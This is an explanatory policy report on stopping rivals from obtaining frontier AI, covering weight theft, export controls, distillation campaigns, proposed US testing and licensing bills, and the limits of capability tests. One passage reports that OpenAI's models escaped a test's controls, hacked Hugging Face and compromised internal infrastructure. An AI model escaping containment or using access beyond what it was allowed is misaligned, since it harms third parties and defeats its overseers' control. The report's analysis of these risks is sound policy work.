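Chip controls make it hard to train a frontier model, but they do little against a rival that obtains a model someone else has trained. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 2,048 chips for about two months. The model's weights take up about 700 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about an hour and a half. One server with eight H200 chips can run the model. That server's TPP is about 126,000, roughly 1% of what a foreign data center may provide to Chinese companies without a license.

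Someone who steals a model's weights would still need thousands of chips to serve millions of customers, so chip controls remain partly effective after a leak. An intelligence agency that wants to search foreign networks for weaknesses needs far fewer chips, as does a developer that wants to study the stolen model or train it further.

### How well developers guard their weights

In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how attackers might steal a model and what would stop them. They identified 38 kinds of attack, including exploiting unknown software flaws, bribing employees and breaking into buildings. They defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attacker each should usually defeat.

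| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A crime syndicate or a disloyal employee | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's cyber agency on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
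| SL5 | The most capable state agencies on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Many of the recommended measures reduce the number of people and machines that can read the weights, while others make the files hard to move. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. At one gigabit per second, a thief inside the network could send out the whole file in a little over two hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same theft takes more than nine days, which gives the security team time to notice it. A thief could still compress the weights or carry them out on a disk.

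Stopping China from stealing model weights requires at least SL4, and probably SL5 for any model that could change the military balance, because Chinese intelligence would make such a model a top priority. The RAND team judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

Developers' public claims fall short of that level. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a security standard meant to protect against criminals, terrorist groups, corporate spies and most employees. It explicitly excluded states that target the company with new methods or recruit its staff, which puts the standard near SL3. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it gave SL5 as an example of a requirement that one company could not meet alone, citing RAND's judgment. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends SL2 for models that could help with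 serious cyberattacks and SL4 for models that could automate AI research, but as levels for the whole industry to adopt. Outsiders can rarely check such claims, because publishing detailed descriptions of a company's defenses would help attackers.

RAND's levels describe human attackers, but developers now also run capable AI agents inside their own networks. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) notes that in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test's controls and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. OpenAI acknowledged that the models had also compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure. An agent that already has access to a developer's machines is more like a disloyal employee than an outside hacker, and it works much faster than either.

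### The short-lived export control on weights

A company may also send weights abroad deliberately, for example to run its model in a data center closer to its customers. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 contained the first American export control on such transfers. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the control covered closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, two to three times the number Meta reported for Llama 3.1. A company needed a license to send such weights to a broad set of countries. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries were exempt unless the destination was under an American arms embargo. The rule also set strict security conditions for storing the most advanced American weights abroad.

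A version of the foreign direct product rule extended the control to some weights produced outside the United States. If a company in Abu Dhabi had trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips, it could have needed an American license to send the weights to another country.

Published weights were exempt whatever their size. American export rules generally do not cover information that anyone can obtain, and requiring a license for a file already available to every foreign developer would achieve nothing. The same reasoning led to a second exemption, for closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. The control would therefore have covered fewer closed models each time someone published a stronger open one, even if the publisher was Chinese and the closed models were American.

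The Trump administration dropped the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, so the weights control never had any practical effect. Holland & Knight reports that the November 2026 rule on remote access formally removed the control from the regulations, along with its extension to foreign-made weights. Stealing weights is still a crime, and developers have commercial reasons to protect them. But no entry on the control list now specifically covers a company that stores its best model in a poorly guarded data center abroad.

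### Keeping research secret

A rival that cannot get the weights may still learn how to build a similar model. Research is difficult to contain because much of it needs little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that about half of the technical innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. A university laboratory can afford that much computing power, and no known method would reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

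Scher also points out that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A frontier developer that has run the large experiments knows which ideas to drop, while a rival with few chips would have to use much of its limited computing power to find out. This knowledge is very easy to leak, because one sentence in a conversation may be enough.

Developers already keep many technical details secret. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and methods, citing competition and safety. A government could also require developers to vet staff for foreign ties, submit papers for review before publication, and divide projects so that few employees know the whole method. Scher lists prepublication review as one way to verify an international halt on AI research, but a state could also use it to keep findings from another state.

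Linwei Ding's case shows why developers worry about insiders. Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers to a personal account while working with Chinese startups. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Vetting might not have caught him, because he had legitimate access when he began. Scher adds that American intelligence agencies use lie detectors to screen staff, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for this purpose.

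Under strict vetting, American developers would also lose many of their best people. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked the careers of leading AI researchers, found that in 2022 about 38% of those working at American institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If the government put training methods on the control list, a laboratory in California would need a license before a Chinese colleague could read its code. Suspicion has driven scientists out of the United States before. Qian Xuesen, a founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lost his security clearance in 1950, left for China five years later, and later led its missile program.

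Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to study safety. An independent researcher who does not know how a developer trained its model cannot easily explain why it misbehaves or check the developer's account. Karnofsky's imagined company shares its safety findings and withholds whatever would speed up a careless rival, but a single finding may both improve safety and speed up a rival. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train AI systems on human ratings, partly to make them follow people's intentions. Five years later, the technique helped turn a language model into ChatGPT. A reviewer deciding whether to allow publication in 2017 would have had to weigh a safety benefit against a commercial effect that almost nobody foresaw.

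### How distillation copies a model's abilities

A rival can also learn from a model by using it. In distillation, a developer sends a strong "teacher" model many prompts and trains a "student" model on the replies. Suppose the developer wants its student to solve harder mathematics problems. It collects 100,000 problems with known answers, asks the teacher for worked solutions, and discards those that end in a wrong answer. The student then reads the remaining solutions one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to the teacher's actual next token, and training adjusts the student's weights to raise that probability. Over a solution of *n* tokens, training reduces this quantity:

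loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability the student gave to the teacher's first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. The student learns some of the teacher's way of solving problems, and its developer doesn't have to discover through costly trial and error which solutions work.

Developers do this routinely with their own models to make small, cheap versions of large ones. The dispute is over companies that do it to someone else's model in violation of the terms of service. Toner (2026), a Georgetown University researcher, told a Senate committee in April that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all recently described such campaigns by Chinese companies. Anthropic, which gave the most detail, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 13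 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini reveal its reasoning.

OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek had improperly used ChatGPT's replies and changed its methods when OpenAI tried to stop it, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The committee traced some of the access to intermediaries who spread requests over thousands of fraudulent accounts. It named three intermediaries and two public software tools that offered companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, as well as two leading Chinese universities, access.

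Spreading the requests across many accounts makes them hard to spot. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could generate in a few weeks. Developers therefore have to look for accounts that send similar prompts, work in shifts or share payment details. Developers can also hide the most useful material, as OpenAI does when it shows customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to share information about suspicious accounts. But *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that nobody can enforce a complete ban on distillation, because any legitimate customer can save a model's replies and use them as training data.

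The accusations became more official in July 2026, after Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios then said, according to Fedasiuk, that Moonshot had built a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model while evading detection. A House Homeland Security Committee press release worded his statement more cautiously, saying that Moonshot "may have operated" a covert platform. So far the public evidence comes mostly from American officials and from companies that compete with those they accuse.

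On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month joint investigation. Their third finding is that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. In the foreword, the two Republican chairmen write that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest outputs. In the same finding, the committees fault American firms for helping to supply training data. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* identifies these firms as data-labeling companies, which pay people to write and grade examples for AI training. Chinese developers can buy that work openly, so stopping fraudulent accounts would not cut off this supply.

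### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

Evidence of fraudulent accounts shows that companies collected outputs, but not how much those outputs improved their models. Measuring that would require training the same model again without the collected data, which only its developer could do.

If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens of useful text, the three companies together would have collected roughly 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, more than 400 times as many. Distilled data on this scale cannot replace the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns language and general knowledge. But it can matter a great deal in the later stages, which use much less data and teach the model to reason, write code and use tools.

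An experiment by DeepSeek shows how much a small model can gain from training on a stronger model's outputs. In its 2025 paper on R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, the company tested two ways of improving an existing 32-billion-parameter model. One version learned by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers, and solved 47% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition. The other trained on about 800,000 worked examples that R1 had helped to produce, and solved 72.6%. The second method was also cheaper. But DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the best existing models might still require stronger base models and more training by trial and error.

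Some American officials and advocates make a larger claim. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* calls distillation critical to DeepSeek's success and notes that DeepSeek's model often introduced itself as ChatGPT. This is weak evidence, because the web is full of ChatGPT transcripts and any model trained on web pages may pick up the name. DeepSeek has said that it did not deliberately train R1 on OpenAI's outputs, though its web data probably contained some. In an April 2026 report, the House Select Committee on China concluded that China could not have a competitive AI industry without imported chipmaking equipment, foreign cloud services, imported memory and stolen model capabilities. Even if losing all four would make China's industry uncompetitive, losing only the stolen capabilities might not.

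Independent researchers mostly expect a smaller effect. Fedasiuk supports penalties for fraudulent extraction, but thinks that ending it would only slow Chinese progress. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in how DeepSeek used trial-and-error training, and he credits Moonshot with developing its own method for coordinating many AI agents. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also finds that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent. It cites Chinese papers that American researchers recognize as genuine innovations and the large share of Chinese researchers at leading AI conferences.

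The strongest argument against blocking distillation is therefore that Chinese developers would do more of this work themselves if they lost access to American outputs. But they would need more chips to do it, and they are short of chips. For this reason, FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group in Washington, calls distillation a loophole in the chip controls. Blocking it would probably lengthen the American lead somewhat, mostly over companies that follow closely behind the best models. It would have less effect on a developer with its own ideas and enough chips to test them.

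### Proposed penalties

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* in the U.S. House of Representatives on April 15. The bill would penalize a "model extraction attack", which means taking a closed American model's capabilities without permission to build or improve another model. The attacker must also have evaded access controls, used false credentials or broken terms of service that forbid such training. Officials could infer the purpose from the number and pattern of queries, coordinated accounts, or how the activity matched another model's development schedule.

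Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the government would have to identify which foreign entities had carried out such attacks and which had supplied them with fraudulent accounts. It would publish a list of attackers and set up a confidential channel for American developers to report new attacks. A committee of officials would then vote on whether to add offenders to the Entity List, and the president could freeze their assets. Most of these measures would work by deterrence rather than denial, because they punish a company after it has collected the outputs. Adding a company to the Entity List can also deny it American chips.

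The definition depends heavily on rules that AI companies write themselves. As introduced, the bill applied to any foreign person who carried out such an attack, even in a friendly country. A doctoral student in Toronto who trained a small model on Claude's replies, against Anthropic's terms, could have fit the definition. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill's aim but wants targeted changes so that it does not discourage legitimate research. Writers at Just Security see value in the bill's lengthy procedures, because the government otherwise bases such sanctions on evidence it doesn't disclose.

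The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of H.R. 8283 on April 22. The Congressional Budget Office expected the work to need five full-time employees and $35 million through 2031, and very few additional people and entities to face penalties (*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). In August four senators introduced a similar bill, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (BLADE Act). *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports on another bipartisan proposal, which would produce federal guidance on resisting distillation.

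In mid-November Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the House bill. Lau and colleagues list the BLADE Act among the texts lawmakers circulated that month for the annual defense bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on December 3 the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to include the three chip bills (the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts).

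The administration promised a crackdown in April, as the Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026) reported, and Fedasiuk argues that it already has the powers to act without a new law. In *AI Distillation Attacks*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asks the White House to state which legal powers it would use and suggests the Entity List and a 2022 law against the theft of intellectual property. Zhipu's case casts doubt on how much the Entity List would achieve. The Chinese developer is already on it, but according to the House committees' November report, American government testers identified one of its models as the most capable open-weight model yet for cyberattacks.

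### When a developer publishes the weights

Developers of open-weight models give away the weights that other developers try to protect. Users can run the model without an account, so the developer can't monitor or block them. They can also distill it more effectively than a closed model, because they can see the probability it assigns to every possible next token, not just the token it outputs. And they can train it further to remove its refusals. The House committees estimate that this takes a few thousand dollars of computing power for Zhipu's model.

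Nobody can recall model weights once they are published. In early 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model only with approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but the files continued to circulate. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can withdraw the model the same day, but if the model is open, it can only stop offering the official download and publish a warning.

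A leading state can forbid its own companies to publish weights, but this only denies a rival what it doesn't already have. Chinese developers publish strong models themselves. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57 on a widely used index in July 2026, three points behind the best closed American model. American companies also build on Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot. An American ban on open release would therefore deprive Chinese developers of little they need and make users in America and abroad more dependent on Chinese models.

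A ban on publishing makes more sense for a model well ahead of anything already available, since the first release of a dangerous ability does the most damage. China may face the same choice, as the House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, people outside China would keep the models they had already downloaded but would not receive later ones.

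### Encryption and intrusion software

The United States has tried to control software exports before. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could usually export products only if the secret keys were short, typically 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a group of computers to try them all. Netscape offered Americans a version of its leading web browser with 128-bit keys and everyone else a version with 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by the weaker version in eight days with about 120 workstations.

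Strong encryption spread abroad despite the export rules. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon left the country. Prosecutors investigated him for three years without bringing charges. The rules did not restrict printed books, so supporters published PGP's source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned a later version back into working software. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. That year a federal appeals panel ruled that encryption source code was protected speech, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000.

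The controls also did lasting damage. Many websites still supported the weakened encryption long after the law changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick some browsers into using it.

This history suggests that controls on AI research or open-weight models may fail. Foreign programmers could build good encryption from published mathematics, and the government could not stop people from copying what was already public. The history is less relevant to closed weights, because a small team can write an encryption program in a few months but cannot recreate a frontier model without a great many chips.

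The second precedent shows how difficult it is to define harmful software. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that coordinate their export controls on weapons and sensitive technology. In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, its 41 members agreed to control "intrusion software". The controls covered the systems used to create, deliver and operate intrusive programs, and the technology for developing them. They exempted the programs themselves, because a computer's owner might carry an infected laptop across a border.

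When BIS proposed an American version in May 2015, security researchers objected that it would also cover their work. They often send one another code that exploits a flaw so that they can fix it, and under the proposal an engineer in California might have needed a license to send such code to a colleague in Germany. BIS withdrew the proposal. In 2017 Wassenaar's members added exceptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks, and an American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

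A law against distillation faces the same difficulty, because an attacker and a safety researcher may send a model similar prompts and save the same replies. The 2017 exceptions treat the same code differently depending on its purpose, and a distillation law could similarly exempt independent testing. Getting other countries to adopt the law through Wassenaar, which does not include China, would be slow because every member, including Russia, has to agree.

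## Testing mandates and licenses as a barrier to foreign developers

A testing mandate limits what a developer may do before someone has examined its model, unlike chip controls and security rules, which limit what the developer can obtain. Most supporters of mandates want to protect the public at home. A mandate is also a barrier to foreign developers if it can keep an untested foreign model from being built or used, which depends on how much power the state has over companies outside its borders.

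### Who has to prove what

A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous. An examiner might give the model 50 programs with hidden security flaws and count how many it breaks into. The examiner bears the burden of proof, because a developer whose model passes may go ahead even if the test was poor.

In a safety case, the developer must show that its system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step of the argument. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. For an AI model, the main claim might be that releasing it will not help amateurs make a biological weapon. The developer could try to show that the model lacks the necessary knowledge or, if it has that knowledge, that safeguards block nearly all requests for such help and that the developer would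 notice a user who got past them. A regulator then looks for gaps, and if one step fails, the developer has to wait, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

A license is legal permission to do something that is otherwise forbidden. The authority that grants it may base its decision on tests, a safety case or both, and can attach conditions or withdraw the license later. The applicant bears the burden of proof. In the United States, for example, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts the evidence from the drug's trials.

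When a developer needs a license matters as much as the standard it must meet. If it needs a license to train a model, the authority can act before a dangerous model exists, but has to judge a system that nobody can test yet. If it needs a license to release the model, officials can examine the finished system, but by then the developer's staff may have been using it for months and a thief may have copied it.

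### What a state can use against a developer abroad

The FDA can make a Swiss company run trials because customs officers can stop unapproved pills at the border and American pharmacies will not stock them. A government has no similar control over an AI model on a Chinese server, so it can make a foreign developer accept a test only by using something it does control.

| What the state controls | What it could require | Who escapes |
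|---|---|---|
| Territory | Anyone who trains or runs models in the country has them tested | Developers with no staff, data centers or property there |
| Market access | Companies pass a test before they sell to residents | Developers that do not need those customers |
| Procurement | Suppliers to the government use only approved models | Everyone who sells to someone else |
| Chips and cloud services | Buyers and renters of chips test what they train | Developers with domestic, smuggled or previously purchased chips |

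Control of chips and cloud services is the only way to apply a testing requirement to a Chinese developer that works and sells entirely in China. The United States has not used this control to require model testing, either in its conditions for selling H200 chips to China or in its rule on remote access. A testing requirement would be hard to check inside a Chinese data center, and a developer might ignore it once it owned the chips. The leading state has more power over a developer that rents chips, because the provider can end the service if the developer stops cooperating.

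### American proposals since 2024

The first of the recent proposals resembled a licensing requirement. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI legislation, summarizes a Senate bill that would have created an office to review models for national security risks and prohibited companies from deploying risky ones. The bill did not become law.

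U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025. It would require every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to join a testing program at the Department of Energy. Officials could ask for the model's code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not deploy the model, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

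Under the bill, a company that takes part and hands over what the department requests may release its model however badly it does on the tests, because the ban applies only to developers that don't cooperate. The program's stated purpose is to give Congress evidence. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend permanent rules, which could include licenses. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

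Cooperating with the testing would be a serious obstacle for a Chinese company even without a pass mark. The company might have to give its weights and training data to the department that maintains American nuclear weapons, which the Chinese government would probably forbid. The bill also counts publishing a model's weights as deployment, so on paper a foreign developer could not avoid the testing by giving the model away.

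President Trump chose a voluntary system in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which he signed on June 2. The order directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which could be well before its public release.

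Some officials had compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Both a May draft and the final order ruled this out. The final order says that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That clause limits what agencies can do under the order, but Congress could still require licenses by law. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* reports that Trump postponed signing an earlier version because he "didn't like certain aspects of it".

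Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, took another approach. They introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23 with four cosponsors from both parties, as *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts. The bill uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but adds duties as a company grows:

- Every frontier developer publishes a report on each new model when it deploys the model or earlier, and reports serious safety incidents within 72 hours.
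- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years also publishes a safety framework, hires an outside auditor every year and registers with the Commerce Department.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period must also hire an independent verification organization, which judges at least every six months whether its safety measures are adequate.

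The government would license the verification organizations rather than the models. A large developer would have to register before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model, but registration means filing a statement of ownership and contacts and paying a fee. The registration provisions do not let officials reject a developer because its model is dangerous. The independent assessment is closer to a safety case. It evaluates whether the developer has reduced the risk of catastrophe enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it.

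The spending thresholds that spare small American companies also spare foreign ones that spend little. A Chinese start-up that had spent $900 million in three years would have to give the United States some reports about its models, but it would not need an audit.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, thinks voluntary access is too weak. On the day Trump signed the order, Gottheimer wrote in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that it "lacks real teeth". On November 10 he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before releasing them or deploying a substantially modified version, and to describe their training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities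 that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

The NSA would have 30 days for each review and could extend it once by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Understaffing at the NSA would therefore let models through under this bill, rather than hold them back as it does at a licensing agency. Gottheimer also argues that private testing organizations, on which the FRONTIER Act relies heavily, lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers.

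Other proposals would apply before or after a release test. A June text from the House Science Committee (2026) would set up voluntary agreements for classified and unclassified evaluations. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous. Such an order would not affect weights that are already published.

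Congress had passed none of these bills by the start of December 2026. Democrats will take over in January with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice.

### One bill and four developers

Testing mandates work unevenly. The American AI Security Act would be an example if it became law and the Commerce Department wrote the regulations to cover anyone who offers a sufficiently capable model to Americans.

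A company in San Francisco finishes a model on January 4, 2027, and gives the NSA access that day. The first review period ends on February 3 and an extended one on March 5. The agency finds that the model can take over one kind of industrial control system and recommends stronger safeguards. The company releases the model after spending three more weeks adding them. It can't realistically avoid the review, because its offices, staff and bank accounts are in the United States.

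A company in Hangzhou sells access to its model over the internet and has American customers. To keep them, it would have to give an American intelligence agency access to the model and explain how it trained the model. It would probably leave the market instead. The United States could enforce its departure by forbidding American cloud companies to resell the service and banks to process the payments. The company would lose revenue but could keep improving the model for customers everywhere else.

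If another Chinese company published its model's weights on a Chinese website without telling the NSA, American officials could order American websites to remove their copies and businesses to stop using the model. A court might treat the order to websites as a restriction on speech. Officials could not remove the original, so a criminal in a third country could download the model on the day of release, whether or not it would have passed the review.

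The fourth company serves only customers in China, so it has no obligations to the United States under the Act, even if its model is the most dangerous of the four.

The bill would therefore stop or delay the American company's release, push one Chinese company out of the American market and barely affect the other two. Zhipu's latest model suggests that the open-weight case is already a problem. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that an American developer judged the model's ability to build complete cyberattacks comparable to that of Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The public gained access to a similar ability within months, even though Mythos Preview was withheld.

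American officials need a developer's cooperation to study a closed foreign model thoroughly, but they can download an open-weight model and test it without asking anyone, as government testers did with Zhipu's. They can then warn hospitals and banks about what the model can do, though attackers have it by then too.

### Keeping Chinese models out of the American market

Some proposals exclude models by origin without testing them. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act, introduced on October 1, 2026, with the New York Republican Nick LaLota, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes a broader ban covering all Chinese-developed models. The Washington Times (2025) reported on an earlier bill that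 would create a public list of AI systems shaped by foreign adversaries. Federal agencies could use a listed system only in certain cases, such as research or counterterrorism. A company could get off the list by showing that it was no longer under the adversary's influence.

Both bills would keep out a Chinese developer however safe its model was, because they treat Chinese control as the danger. That is reasonable if the fear is espionage or sabotage, but it gives the developer no reason to test for other dangers.

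A federal procurement ban would also not affect most American use of Chinese models. The House committees found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. They requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, whose coding tool relies on a Chinese model. Businesses choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. According to the committees, the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on both price and performance.

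The committees compare Chinese models to telephone network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. A congressional committee warned in 2012 that Huawei's equipment was a threat, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. Chinese models could be harder to remove than that equipment because anyone can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product. An agency that buys a customer service program may not know which model the program uses, and the supplier may not know either if it bought the model from someone else.

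A broader ban would have some legal precedent. The Commerce Department can prohibit technology from foreign adversaries under rules on the information technology supply chain. In June 2024 it used them to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States, and three months later Kaspersky could no longer send updates to American customers. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, but a downloaded model doesn't need them, so a company that already had one could keep using it unless officials found out.

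The case for a broad ban also depends on how people use the model. Someone who types into a Chinese company's app sends data to servers that the Chinese government may be able to search, but an American company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines sends no data to China. The model's answers may still contain hidden flaws or political bias, though the company can reduce these risks through testing and further training. Banning both uses would take a cheap tool away from the American company to remove a smaller risk. The committees' first recommendation was to build an American alternative, and a ban before one exists would leave businesses to pay more for closed models or use weaker ones.

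A ban would also not protect Americans from people who use Chinese models against them. The committees point to break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese-developed tool for testing network security, powered by a DeepSeek model. The attacker could have used the same tool even if the banks had been forbidden to use Chinese AI.

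### Whether a large market's rules spread abroad

A state may not need to force foreign developers to follow its rules if they decide that access to its market is worth the effort. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012, after the seat of the European Union's main institutions. A company that wants European customers changes its product to meet European rules. If making a separate version for other countries would cost more than it saved, the company sells the stricter version everywhere. It may then ask its own government for similar rules so that its domestic competitors face the same costs.

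AI testing seems well suited to this effect. A developer usually sells the same underlying model around the world, so a dangerous ability found in a European test matters to its American and Japanese customers too. But a developer can also block European users or switch off a feature for them, which is much cheaper than training a second model. In a 2022 study of the then-proposed European AI law, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung expected some of the law's rules to spread in this way and others to stay in Europe.

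The EU AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models started to apply in August 2025. It covers anyone who places such a model on the European market, wherever they are based. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

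The early evidence is mixed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral all signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice, which explains how to comply. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. So American companies adopted a good deal of European policy without an American law requiring it. It is harder to say how much they changed, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had their own safety frameworks, which the code drew on.

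No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories in August 2025. When Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek in January of that year, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still download the weights of its models.

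Companies may also keep products out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld from European users the versions of its Llama models that could interpret images, saying that European regulation was unpredictable. Meta was mainly concerned about privacy law, but a testing mandate could have the same result. Europeans would then have fewer products, and the model would still be released unchanged in the rest of the world.

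Other governments have copied parts of the European approach. South Korea's general AI law, passed in December 2024, also sets special duties for high-impact uses and requires some foreign companies to appoint a local representative. But the countries most likely to copy European rules are those that trade heavily with Europe and share its concerns. China has its own system, which requires companies to register many public AI services and assess them for security, including their political content. A Chinese developer may therefore do very little testing for the risks that worry US or EU officials, even if it tests thoroughly for those its own government fears.

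### What tests cannot find

A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one. Suppose an examiner asks a model 300 times to break into a protected computer, and it fails every time. If the attempts are independent and the true success rate is *p*, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is about 1%. The examiner can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 1%. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker who tried 10,000 times would succeed about 100 times.

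Even that conclusion holds only for the prompts and tools the examiner used. A model that fails a test could later pass it with the same weights if someone writes better instructions or connects it to specialized software, and further training could also improve its results. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson and colleagues, 2023) reviewed such techniques and estimated that many of them improved results as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would.

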